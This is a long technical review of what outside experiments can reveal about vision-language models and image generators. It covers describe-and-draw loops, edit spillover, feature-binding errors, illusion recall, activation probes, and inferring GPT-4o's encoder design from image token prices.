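After enough cycles, a loop's content may depend little on where it began. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 loops of 100 cycles each, in which Stable Diffusion XL drew pictures and LLaVA described them. They started from 100 varied prompts and ran LLaVA at seven temperatures. One loop began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Other loops ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. When Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions by their sentence embeddings, they got 12 groups.

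The number 12 is only a rough summary. Hintze and colleagues used an algorithm that divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher requests, and they chose 12 because adding more groups beyond that didn't help much. Analysing each temperature separately gave between 14 and 20 groups. Some groups are broad, such as "sports and action imagery", so two loops in the same group didn't necessarily end with the same picture. The general finding still looks sound, because loops at every temperature reached the same kinds of scene from very different starting points.

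The instructions probably made the results more dramatic. Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" and in no more than 50 words. A short description drops most of the details, and an artistic one is likely to add details such as storm clouds. They acknowledge that the word limit may have strengthened the effect, but they couldn't easily test this because embeddings of short and long texts aren't directly comparable.

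They also paired each of four describers with each of four generators and ran 40 loops per pair. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from one step to the next, and the generator for only 0.2%. About 85% of the variation came from neither model nor from particular pairings. The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding a larger effect for the describer, because the researchers measured change in the descriptions, which the describer writes. Even so, it is a good reason not to interpret the result of a loop as a fact about the image generator.

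Drift towards common scenes could also explain Zhao and colleagues' breakdowns. The content of Hintze and colleagues' loops changed fastest at the start and settled into a steady rate after about 20 cycles, so a five-round game would fall entirely within the period of rapid drift. A cow and a can might separate because the loop is moving towards pastoral scenes, which suit cows but not cans. The score would then measure how well each concept fits those scenes. Zhao and colleagues' longer descriptions should slow the drift, but their loops might still tend towards certain scenes. Recording which new objects appear when a concept disappears would help distinguish the two explanations.

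Under certain conditions, a chain provably converges to a learner's prior, but a loop of two different models may not meet those conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't justify treating the 12 motifs as the models' priors about what pictures contain.

It isn't clear whether a loop's starting point affects where it ends up. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, studied several other kinds of feedback, including models retrained on their own pictures. They argue that a loop settles into one stable pattern only if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the start and each pass reduces the variety of the internal features. When they repeatedly applied CycleGAN, a pair of networks that turn horses into zebras and back, the pictures settled into separate groups instead. Hintze and colleagues' motifs might be separate groups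 of this kind, or a single loop might move between them. A few of their longer runs did move from one motif to another, which favours the second possibility, but they didn't study this systematically. Running many loops from the same prompt would show whether that prompt always leads to the same motif, and anyone could do this with a closed system.

A loop can be more informative when it is very short and the description deliberately leaves something out. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, showed photos of people to LLaVA-Next and told it to describe only the person's emotion or activity. Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and "they". Stable Diffusion 3.5 then drew a new picture from each description, so it had to choose the person's sex, age and ethnicity itself. Among happy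 faces, the share that looked female rose from 59% to 92% after one cycle, and the share that looked Asian fell from 16% to under 1%. (A LLaVA model assigned these labels to the generated pictures, because there were too many to label by hand.)

This doesn't prove that the generator links happiness with women. The share of angry faces that looked female also rose, from about 34% to 84%, so the generator may draw women for most close-up portraits, whatever the emotion. A second dataset, with photos of everyday scenes, gives some evidence of a specific link, since 77% of the generated people were female for happiness and 57% for anger. But the original photos differed too (50% and 14% female), and some descriptions may have revealed the person's sex. Generating many images of "a person" with no emotion in the prompt would supply the missing baseline.

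### Edits that spread

Image editors provide a more direct test. An editor receives a picture and an instruction to change one part of it, and should leave the rest alone. If changing one object also changes another, the model may have represented the two as connected. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) asked an editor to change the sign on "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The editor changed the sign, but it also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" to "Xinhua Special Noodles" on a distant menu that the instruction hadn't mentioned.

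Li and Chu tested five image-editing models on 200 pictures containing Chinese text, including street scenes, receipts and app screenshots. Each picture had a box around the text to be changed. They compared the pictures before and after the edit, pixel by pixel, and collected every changed patch of at least 100 pixels outside the box. They called a patch "far" if it was more than 1.5 box diagonals from the centre of the box, and "related" if CLIP's embeddings of the patch and the edited text had a cosine similarity above 0.80. They took far, related patches as evidence that a model understands relations in the world, and near, unrelated patches as a sign that the edit had leaked into its surroundings.

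| Editor | Pixels changed outside the box | Changed patches per picture | Far, related patches per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 11.5% | 89.0 | 27.8 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 11.1% | 240.8 | 64.3 |
| FireRed | 7.6% | 79.6 | 29.0 |
| WanX 2.6 | 6.9% | 104.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-2511 | 3.5% | 40.2 | 16.3 |

Li and Chu's figures don't support their conclusion that Google's Nano Banana Pro shows the strongest understanding of the world. Three of the other four editors, Seedream, FireRed and WanX, had more far, related patches. Li and Chu set Seedream aside because its changes were scattered and mostly looked like noise, but FireRed and WanX still had more of these patches than Nano Banana Pro.

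The density of changes fell steeply with distance from the box, by a factor of about 200 for Nano Banana Pro. But the share of changed patches that counted as related stayed between 39% and 53% for Nano Banana Pro, and between 49% and 58% for Qwen-2511, at every distance. Li and Chu's main argument is that this steady share is direct evidence of understanding, since leakage should fade with distance.

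The threshold undermines that argument. CLIP gives any two patches of text a fairly high similarity score, about 0.78 on average, so Li and Chu set the threshold near the median. About half of all patches will then count as related whatever caused them to change, and that share will stay about the same at every distance even if the changes are random. The balance between understanding and leakage also depends on the threshold. At 0.70, Nano Banana Pro had 8.4 far, related patches for every near, unrelated one, and at 0.90 it had 0.2.

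CLIP similarity is a poor measure of meaning here. Li and Chu acknowledge that it may be higher for two unrelated signs than for a sign and a menu from the same restaurant. An editor can also make distant patches look more alike without connecting them. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes how editors that redraw the whole picture gradually shift areas that should stay unchanged towards the textures and style those editors tend to produce. Since Li and Chu took both patches from the edited picture, a shared style could raise the patches' similarity score.

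Some of the changes might have happened without any edit. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then copy the copy, for 100 steps. Each copy introduced small errors, and the damage was obvious after roughly five to ten steps. One cartoon character's eyes contained red, orange, purple and blue, but the copies soon kept only the red and blue. The errors in a single copy are often too faint to see, so they may not explain why 11.5% of the pixels changed in Li and Chu's test. But running the same copying instruction once on each of their pictures would show how much change to subtract as copying error.

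Tang and colleagues also found something closer to true spillover. When they had the editor add 100 different fruits to a table, one at a time, it sometimes replaced an existing fruit instead, such as a papaya with a watermelon. This might mean that the model confuses members of the same category. However, the table held only fruit, so the editor had no unrelated object to replace.

Li and Chu planned comparisons that would answer most of these objections, using related and unrelated text at different distances from the edit, but they report no results. The ideal picture would show two menus of the same size at the same distance from the sign, one from Old Wang's restaurant and one from another restaurant. After the edit, a text reader would check whether the wording of either menu had changed. If Old Wang's menu changed in 30% of trials and the other in 5%, the editor must have connected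 the sign with the menu that shares its name. Swapping the menus' positions would rule out an effect of location.

That would establish a link, but not where it is in the system. Nano Banana Pro reasons in text before it draws, and Google returns only a summary of that reasoning. The model might infer in text that a renamed shop needs a new menu. The changed menu would then show what the model can infer about shops rather than how it encodes the picture. The model might also interpret the instruction as a request to replace the name everywhere. Telling it to leave all other text alone would test that explanation, and any change that persisted would be better evidence of a connection that the editor can't easily suppress.

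## Do visual mistakes show what a model fails to represent?

A VLM that describes a red square and a green circle as a green square and a red circle has evidently registered both colours and both shapes but paired them wrongly. An outsider can learn more from such a mistake than from a low benchmark score, because the mistake suggests which information the model lost or misused.

Researchers borrow a method from perceptual psychology to produce informative mistakes. They vary one property of a picture, hold the rest fixed, and look at how the pattern of errors changes. Holding the rest fixed takes care because more dots usually cover more total area, so a model could pick the side with more dots without representing number. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) deals with this by varying how the number of dots relates to their total area, so that area alone doesn't always give the right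 answer.

### Keeping colours with their shapes

Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. People usually solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly to do this, they sometimes report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle.

Whether a model is prone to this error depends on how it encodes objects. A conjunctive code has a separate pattern for every combination of features, so eight colours and eight shapes require 64 patterns. A compositional code reuses one pattern per colour and one per shape, 16 in all, and whatever the model learns about red things carries over to red things of every shape. The drawback appears when a picture has several objects. If a model simply added up the vectors for the features it found, a red square and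 a green circle would give

red + square + green + circle,

and a green square and a red circle would give the same sum. No readout could then tell the two pictures apart. Real VLMs typically have a vector for each image patch, so they don't have to lose the pairings altogether, but objects that share features can still interfere with one another.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for signs of this interference in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded. In the easy condition of their visual search test, each picture had 4 to 50 red circles, half also had one green circle, and the model had to say whether anything was green. In the hard condition, it looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target.

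All four models were perfect in the easy condition, however many circles there were. In the hard condition, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, since it made no difference in the easy condition. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found that searching by size can be similarly easy. When one circle differed greatly in size from the others, GPT-4o located it 83% of the time, regardless of how many others there were.

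But the two conditions also differ in that the easy search requires only colour, while the hard one also requires telling a small L from a small T. Accuracy also fell in a version with rendered spheres and cubes, which are easier to tell apart, so difficulty distinguishing the letters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Searching for an L among Ts of the same colour would have been a cleaner control.

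Campbell and colleagues also had the VLMs count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six, which is close to the limit for people who have to estimate at a glance. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods. The VLMs counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

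Campbell and colleagues attribute these miscounts to interference, because identical objects draw on the same features. But swapping the features of identical red circles changes nothing, so the miscounts can't be mix-ups of colour and shape. The models may have confused the objects' locations instead. They could also have lost their place while writing out a long list of red circles, since the prompt told them to describe each object before giving the total.

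Scene descriptions provide more specific evidence. Campbell and colleagues call three objects a feature triplet when one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, as with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features may report a yellow X. The models made more errors when describing pictures with more triplets, but the error score included every kind of discrepancy, so it doesn't show how many errors were mix-ups like the yellow X.

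In a final test, Campbell and colleagues split the picture. Each trial of an analogy task involved three pairs of objects, shown either in one image or in three. GPT-4V's accuracy at listing all the objects' features was 85% with one image and 100% with three, and GPT-4o's accuracy at naming a single feature rose from 86% to 94%. So these models could usually recognise the objects in each pair, and had more trouble when all the pairs appeared together. (Splitting may also have given each pair more image tokens, which would help for a different reason.)

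Campbell and colleagues conclude that binding errors imply a model reuses the same features for different objects, because a conjunctive code wouldn't produce interference. This assumes that interference caused the errors, which nobody outside the companies could check by looking inside the four models.

### How newer models do

By mid-2026, the leading models had largely stopped failing at this kind of search. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 98%, or one mistake in 50 pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it answered directly and 98% when it could reason first.

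Wick also ran a search in a single colour, with a black T among black Ls. Opus 4.8 was right every time, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only to 96% at 32 letters. The counting test is less informative because it used at most four targets, which the 2024 models could already handle. Wick didn't test GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

How the newer models succeed is less clear. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter in the hard search, but almost no more in a search by colour alone. People's search times follow the same pattern, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was checking letters one at a time. But people need more time per letter to establish that a target is absent, while GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens to do so. Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens in total and still answered correctly, so it must have tracked which colour went with which shape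 well enough without working through the letters in writing.

### Seeing or recalling

A model can answer questions about familiar pictures from memory, but not questions about the colours of coloured letters, because letters have no usual colour. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A VLM that says they are the same size may have compared them, or it may have recognised a famous illusion and given the textbook answer. Altering the picture so that the two circles differ in size tests which of these it did.

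In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 classic illusions and made control pictures without the misleading surroundings. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different, and counted a response as correct only if both answers were right.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
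|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 recognised the change in about half of the altered controls but in almost none of the altered illusions. The illusion's surroundings must therefore have contributed to the error, and recall is the obvious explanation. Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on illusions by the drop on controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on illusions and 44 on controls, a ratio of 1.97, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell by about the same amount on both.

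Recall doesn't fully explain even GPT-5's errors, since it missed nearly half of the changes when there was no illusion to remember. Its accuracy on the controls also fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, which is odd because a bigger difference should be easier to see.

Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by 64 points, which they take as a sign that it could see the difference once it stopped relying on memory. But its accuracy on the original pictures fell by 84 points. A model would produce similar figures without comparing anything if it switched from calling nearly everything the same to calling nearly everything different.

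Researchers apply the same idea to everyday objects with counterfactual pictures, which are photos edited to contradict what the model has learned. For example, they make a banana blue or give an ostrich a third leg. If the model still answers "yellow" or "two", its expectations determined the answer, but we can't tell from the answer whether it encoded the blue or the extra leg.

### Comparing answers with activations

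Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested the inference about compositional codes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model whose activations can be measured directly. They showed it single letters in four shapes and four colours, and measured how similar its activations were for every pair of the 16 combinations. If the code is compositional, the activations for a red L should be more similar to those for a red T than to those for a green H, because the colour is the same. They should not be more similar if the code is conjunctive.

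The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. If sharing one feature counts as half similarity, a perfectly compositional code would also correlate with the conjunctive pattern at about 0.63, because in both patterns every combination is most similar to itself. The lower figure is therefore not partial support for a conjunctive code.

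In crowded pictures, the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, as the interference account predicts. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to give each object's coordinates before answering, and another to answer directly. Both learned the tasks, but when pictures contained more objects than in training, the direct version's counting accuracy fell to 0%, while the version that gave coordinates still did well.

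So at least one open model has the kind of code that Campbell and colleagues inferred from the errors of closed models. That makes their inference more credible, although GPT-4o may have worked differently. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a more direct check for open models, a probing method that measures how much information an image encoder's activations contain about which features belong together.

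Other studies of open models have found information in the activations that never reaches the answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an influential 2025 paper by Fu and colleagues, found that VLMs do worse on visual tasks than direct readouts of their own image encoders. In one task, the model is given a photo with a marked point on an object and has to choose the matching point from four in another photo. A readout can choose the point whose vectors are most similar to those of the marked one. Fu and colleagues attributed the gap to the language model's poor use of the visual information it receives.

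Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten open VLMs 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. To see how strongly a model had registered the colour, they measured the distance between its activations for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. This distance was about the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Linear probes also identified the colour about equally well in both cases. They conclude that the models encode the blue even when what they have learned about bananas leads them to answer "yellow".

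That seems right for these pictures, though some of the supporting evidence adds little. Across seven models, the gap between the two answers' final logits predicted how often the model was right (a rank correlation of 0.85), but this is expected because the logits determine the answer. In another test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the blue banana's activations with those from a yellow one, and 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. This confirms that the activations carry the colour, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes doesn't use it.

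Colour is also about the easiest thing for a model to encode, and results for counts are more mixed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read the count from each layer of the language model, then looked at edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count.

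In 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe gave the true count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer, before favoring the familiar count in later layers. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new examples. In the other half of the 3B model's errors and over a third of the 7B model's, the probe never detected the true count this clearly. The model may not have encoded it, or the probe may have missed it. "Arbitration, not blindness" is therefore too simple a summary for counting, where both may occur.

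Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that the question was about. Zhang then tested six open VLMs on 83 of the cases where this barely affected one model's answer probabilities. Probes on the models' image encoders could tell blurred pictures from sharp ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang interprets this to mean that the encoders have visual information that the language models don't use.

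This is weaker evidence than the banana and ostrich results. The probe detected the blur, not the answer to the question, and a model's answer need not change if the blurred region still shows enough to answer the question. Random guessing would also give the probe 50% accuracy, so subtracting one percentage from the other exaggerates the gap.

### Things without names

A model may use visual information more effectively when that information can be put into words. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* with the point-matching task. They divided the points on objects into those with well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a readout of the activations matched 68.6% of named points correctly, and the model's best answers were right 65.3% of the time, a gap of 3.3 percentage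 points. For unnamed points, the figures were 61.6% and 47.9%, a gap of 13.7 percentage points.

The difference was larger for drawn shapes. Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly up to 97.3% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars, but only 29.0% of the time with random squiggles, where guessing would give 25%. The readout reached 74.2% on the squiggles. Reasoning in words lowered the 8B model's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues also taught models arbitrary names for new shapes, which improved performance. They argue that VLMs turn visual comparisons into comparisons of words whenever they can.

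Zhang (2026), who is not the Zhang of the blurring study, disputes part of this in *Seen but Unsaid*. The readout compares activations at exactly the right locations, which the model has to find for itself. When the matching shapes are also identical copies, such a readout does little more than confirm that the pixels are the same. Zhang therefore trained a probe only on the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time and this probe 64%. Both were right more often on shapes with names, by similar amounts, so the gap between them differed by only 1.8 points.

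Even the information this probe found may not affect the model's answer. When Zhang removed or amplified the activation directions the probe relied on, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. For matching points in real photos, the probe did no better than the model's own answers. The photos' visual tokens contained information about the match, but most of it never reached the place where the model forms its answer.

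Both studies found that models do better on things with names. The studies differ on where the rest of the information goes, and the result depends on which activations the probe can access. A measured "gap between seeing and saying" therefore always depends on the readout, and a readout with privileged information can make the gap look larger than it is.

### What a wrong answer supports

An error is usually evidence about the whole path from image to answer, and seldom about the encoder alone. The open-model studies have found the "missing" information inside models that answered wrongly, which shows that Anderson's point about representations and the processes that use them matters in practice.

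A pattern of errors can support somewhat stronger conclusions than a single error. If a model fails only when distractors share features with the target, low visual resolution is a poor explanation. Memorization is a good explanation if the model fails only on famous illusions. Neither pattern shows which layer the error comes from.

Correct answers are better evidence that a model has the information somewhere, but they are also ambiguous about which part of the model supplied it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how open VLMs identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. They stopped the patches showing a part from exchanging information with the rest of the picture. When they did this only in the image encoder, the language model largely rebuilt the missing information from the other patches, but performance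 collapsed when they did it in the language model too. An outsider who finds that a closed VLM recognises ears therefore can't tell whether its image encoder identified them or its language model worked them out.

A model can sometimes answer correctly using very little of the picture. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step until no outlines remained. On RePOPE, a test of whether objects are present, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and over 90% of those were correct. Some may have come from colours and layout that survived the blur, and others from knowledge of what such pictures usually contain. Either way, the benchmark gave credit for answers that didn't depend on the visual detail it was supposed to test.

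### Narrowing the options from outside

A researcher without access to activations can still rule out some explanations for a visual mistake by changing the test. Suppose a closed VLM says that a three-legged ostrich in an image has two legs.

Researchers can change the form of the answer, for example by asking whether the animal has more than two legs, or whether it has an even number. If the model gets these right, it encoded the extra leg and went wrong in producing the number. Asking opposite questions also helps identify models that answer by habit. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to a question and its opposite 47% of the time, so its errors are weak evidence about its vision. GPT-5 did this only about 8% of the time.

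A researcher can replace the picture with a matched text version, for example by writing that an ostrich-like bird is standing on a left leg, a middle leg and a right leg, and then ask how many legs it has. If the model still answers "two", its expectations override even plain text, and a failure of vision isn't needed to explain the error. If it answers "three", the information is lost somewhere between the pixels and a usable description. A researcher can also test the steps of a task separately. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang found that Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and could find a named shape among the options. Its accuracy on these two steps implied a success rate of about 82% on the whole matching task, but it achieved only 63%. Some of the errors therefore arise when the model combines the steps, and an outsider could run the same comparison on a closed model.

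A researcher could crop or circle the relevant region, such as the ostrich's legs, to test whether the model can use the information there when directed to it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) includes a scavenger hunt in which each shape in a grid has a label naming the next shape to find. OpenAI's o4-mini often answered that it couldn't read the labels, but it read them when shown 20 tiles one at a time. An inability to read individual tiles evidently didn't cause the failure, though the model may still have had trouble reading them as part of a full grid.

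Cues can improve a model's performance even when they add no information about the objects. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each picture and told the model to scan it section by section. They scored visual search so that a model that always denied seeing the target would get zero. GPT-4o's average search score on flat shapes rose from 0.48 to 0.73, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8% on drawings, but only from 29.8% to 35.7% on natural photos. Instructions without the lines weren't enough. Since the lines added no information about any object's colour or shape, the original pictures must have contained enough detail for at least the searches that improved, so resizing can't explain those failures.

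A cue can also mislead. When Sun and colleagues added alignment marks or grids to size illusions, 13 of their 15 models did better on the original pictures, but 12 did worse on the altered ones. The marks may have made the illusions easier to recognise, and so easier to answer from memory. Experimenters therefore need to test cues on pictures where the familiar answer is wrong. Even if a cue helps there, it changes both the encoder's input and the model's later processing, so the improvement can't show whether the encoder or the later processing caused the original mistake.

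## Can a model's image encoder and image decoder be identified from outside?

Outsiders can rarely tell from a wrong answer which part of a model failed, and working out how the parts are built is harder. They have tried to do this most often with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company has since replaced. One attempt used the price of an image to try to deduce the design of the image encoder. Another used thousands of generated pictures to infer how GPT-4o's image generator turned its tokens into pixels.

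### Why 170 tokens?

GPT-4o's service cut large pictures into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. It charged 170 tokens for each tile, plus 85 for a small version of the whole picture. In *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens* (2024), Oran Looney argued that 170 was too odd a number to be just a price. OpenAI usually picks round prices, and it usually picks powers of two for internal dimensions, sometimes multiplied by three. Perhaps the encoder turned each tile into 170 vectors. A square tile suggests a square grid of vectors, and 13 × 13 is 169, which would leave one vector to summarise the whole tile.

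YOLOv3, an object detector from about 2018, set a precedent by ending in a 13 × 13 grid with one vector per cell. Looney also sketched a convolutional network (a common design for processing images) that shrinks a 512-pixel tile to 13 × 13 in five identical steps. A more modern sketch produced a 12 × 12 grid. Such an encoder is therefore possible, but an engineer can choose layers to reach almost any grid size, so the fit is weak evidence that the model uses one.

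Looney then tested this hypothesis by drawing square grids of coloured symbols and asking GPT-4o for the shape and colour in every cell. If the encoder had a 13 × 13 grid of vectors, accuracy should have stayed high up to roughly that size. Instead, it was perfect up to 5 × 5 and then fell quickly, to 38 of 49 cells at 7 × 7 and no better than chance at 13 × 13. Looney concluded that the hypothesis was wrong.

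He next looked for sums of smaller grids, as if the encoder described the tile at several levels of detail. One recipe, with a single extra token to mark the start of the image, gives both prices:

1 + 1² + 3² + 5² + 7² = 85

1 + 1² + 2² + 3² + 5² + 7² + 9² = 170

It needs a 2 × 2 grid that appears only in the second sum, and it includes grids well beyond 5 × 5. Another recipe stops where the accuracy did, using three vectors per cell and five separators:

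3 × (1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) + 5 = 170

This version doesn't explain the 85. It gives 94 with four grids and four separators, and 45 with three of each. Looney admitted that none of the versions was neat. Someone who can choose the grids, the vectors per cell and the number of markers can reach almost any total, so reaching 170 doesn't support any of the versions.

### What the grid errors leave open

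Looney may have given up the 13 × 13 grid too easily. The prediction assumed that one vector can describe about one symbol, but a vector with thousands of numbers could describe several, and GPT-4o's reading of text suggests that this happens. Looney notes that a single tile can hold 400 to 500 tokens' worth of small but readable text, and that GPT-4o could transcribe long passages accurately. An encoder limited to 25 items per tile couldn't support that. He suggests that OpenAI ran a separate text-recognition program and passed the words to the model, though he acknowledges that OpenAI didn't charge for those words. A simpler explanation seems to be that the encoder kept more detail than the symbol test revealed.

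The errors could also have come from later processing. For a 13 × 13 grid, the model has to write 169 entries in order, and skipping one cell can shift the rest of its row. GPT-4o also had trouble with crowded displays in other tests of visual errors.

Tiling is a further complication. According to the billing rules in OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision*, the service scales a high-detail picture for GPT-4o until its shorter side is 768 pixels, then counts the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover it. A square picture therefore needs four tiles. If Looney's pictures were tiled this way, no single 13 × 13 grid covered a whole picture, and the expected limit would have been higher than 13.

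Two changes would make the test more informative. The first is to vary the number of symbols independently of their spacing, for example by putting 25 symbols in one corner as close together as in the 13 × 13 picture. If GPT-4o read them all, the number of symbols must have caused the earlier failures; otherwise, the spacing probably did. The second is to move one small symbol across a tile a few pixels at a time. If cell borders cause errors, the errors should recur about every 39 pixels if the tile has 13 cells to a side, and about every 102 pixels if it has five.

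### The transparency test

Looney got a cleaner result from a side experiment. A PNG image can store four numbers for each pixel: red, green, blue and alpha, which sets the pixel's opacity. A fully transparent pixel still has a colour, though ordinary viewers don't show it. Looney made four pictures, each with one word in black or white on a transparent background whose hidden colour was black or white.

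A service could handle such a file in several ways. It could ignore alpha and use the hidden colours, or it could place the picture on a white or black background. Each option predicts a different set of readable words:

| Text and hidden background | If alpha is ignored | If placed on white | If placed on black | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black on black | Unreadable | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
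| Black on white | Readable | Readable | Unreadable | Readable |
| White on black | Readable | Unreadable | Readable | Readable |
| White on white | Unreadable | Unreadable | Readable | Unreadable |

GPT-4o's results match the first option in every row. As a further check, Looney made every pixel in a picture of a platypus transparent. A person would see a blank image, but GPT-4o described the platypus.

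This test works better than the symbol grids because the rival explanations predict different results and each answer is a single word, so the model can't lose its place. It also supports only a modest conclusion, that alpha had no effect on what GPT-4o could read. The service may have discarded alpha before the image reached the encoder, so the result is evidence about the path into the model, not about the encoder's grid. The test dates from 2024, but anyone could repeat it on a current VLM in a few minutes.

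### Does a bill count vectors?

The argument from 170 depends on OpenAI charging one token for each internal vector. The image pricing of GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, makes that doubtful. Strathweb's *How GPT-4o-mini can be simultaneously 20x cheaper and 2x more expensive* points out that a low-resolution image counted as 85 tokens on GPT-4o and 2,833 on GPT-4o mini. It would be strange for the smaller model to use 33 times as many vectors.

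The dollar prices suggest a better explanation. The mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, and the first version of GPT-4o cost $5.00, which is 33⅓ times as much. Multiplying GPT-4o's token counts by the same factor gives

85 × 33⅓ = 2,833 and 170 × 33⅓ = 5,667.

These are exactly the mini's charges for a low-resolution image and for a tile. OpenAI apparently chose the mini's token counts so that an image would cost the same as on the original GPT-4o. When a later version of GPT-4o halved the price to $2.50, images cost twice as much on the mini as on GPT-4o. Strathweb also mentions a theory that the mini had no vision of its own and passed images to GPT-4o. Equal prices would fit that theory, but also a decision to charge the same for images on both models.

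The charges for other models make it less likely that GPT-4o's 170 is a real count of vectors that OpenAI scaled up for the mini. OpenAI charges 150 tokens for the same tile on o1 and o3, 140 on GPT-5 and 129 on a model for operating computers. On each of these models, the base charge is about half the tile charge. If the charges counted vectors, OpenAI would have had to redesign the grid repeatedly while keeping that ratio. It more likely adjusted a price. OpenAI also charges only the base amount for a low-detail image, about half the charge for a tile, although it states that the model receives a version of 512 by 512 pixels, the same size as a tile.

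For newer models, OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows both the patch count and the multiplier that converts it into billed tokens. This multiplier is 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra, 1.62 for GPT-5 mini and 2.46 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. The smaller models' higher multipliers seem to compensate for their lower prices per token. The patch count is therefore a more plausible guide to the encoder's grid than the billed token count, and the developer guide calls it the image-token count. Even so, a network can merge neighbouring patches or add extra vectors without this showing in the bill.

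Linear algebra makes it possible to recover a language model's width from its full logits, but no such rule connects the tokens charged for an image to the encoder. A charge can therefore match a plausible token grid by coincidence. For high-fidelity image inputs, GPT Image 1, an OpenAI image generator, adds 4,160 tokens if the picture is square and 6,240 if it is closer to portrait or landscape. The first number is 64 × 65, which could mean 64 rows of 64 tokens with a marker at the end of each row. The second is 96 × 65, which would fit a portrait picture with 96 such rows. But a landscape picture with 64 rows of 96 tokens would need 64 × 97 = 6,208 tokens, and the charge is 6,240 for both shapes. Both numbers are also multiples of 65, the model's base charge for an image, so the factor of 65 may come from the pricing rather than the encoder.

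### Two ways to turn tokens into pixels

OpenAI has disclosed more about how GPT-4o generated images. In an addendum to the model's safety report, OpenAI (2025) described the image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, unlike DALL·E, a diffusion model. The Verge reported that GPT-4o generated images from left to right and top to bottom. These descriptions don't specify what the pieces were or how a decoder turned them into pixels.

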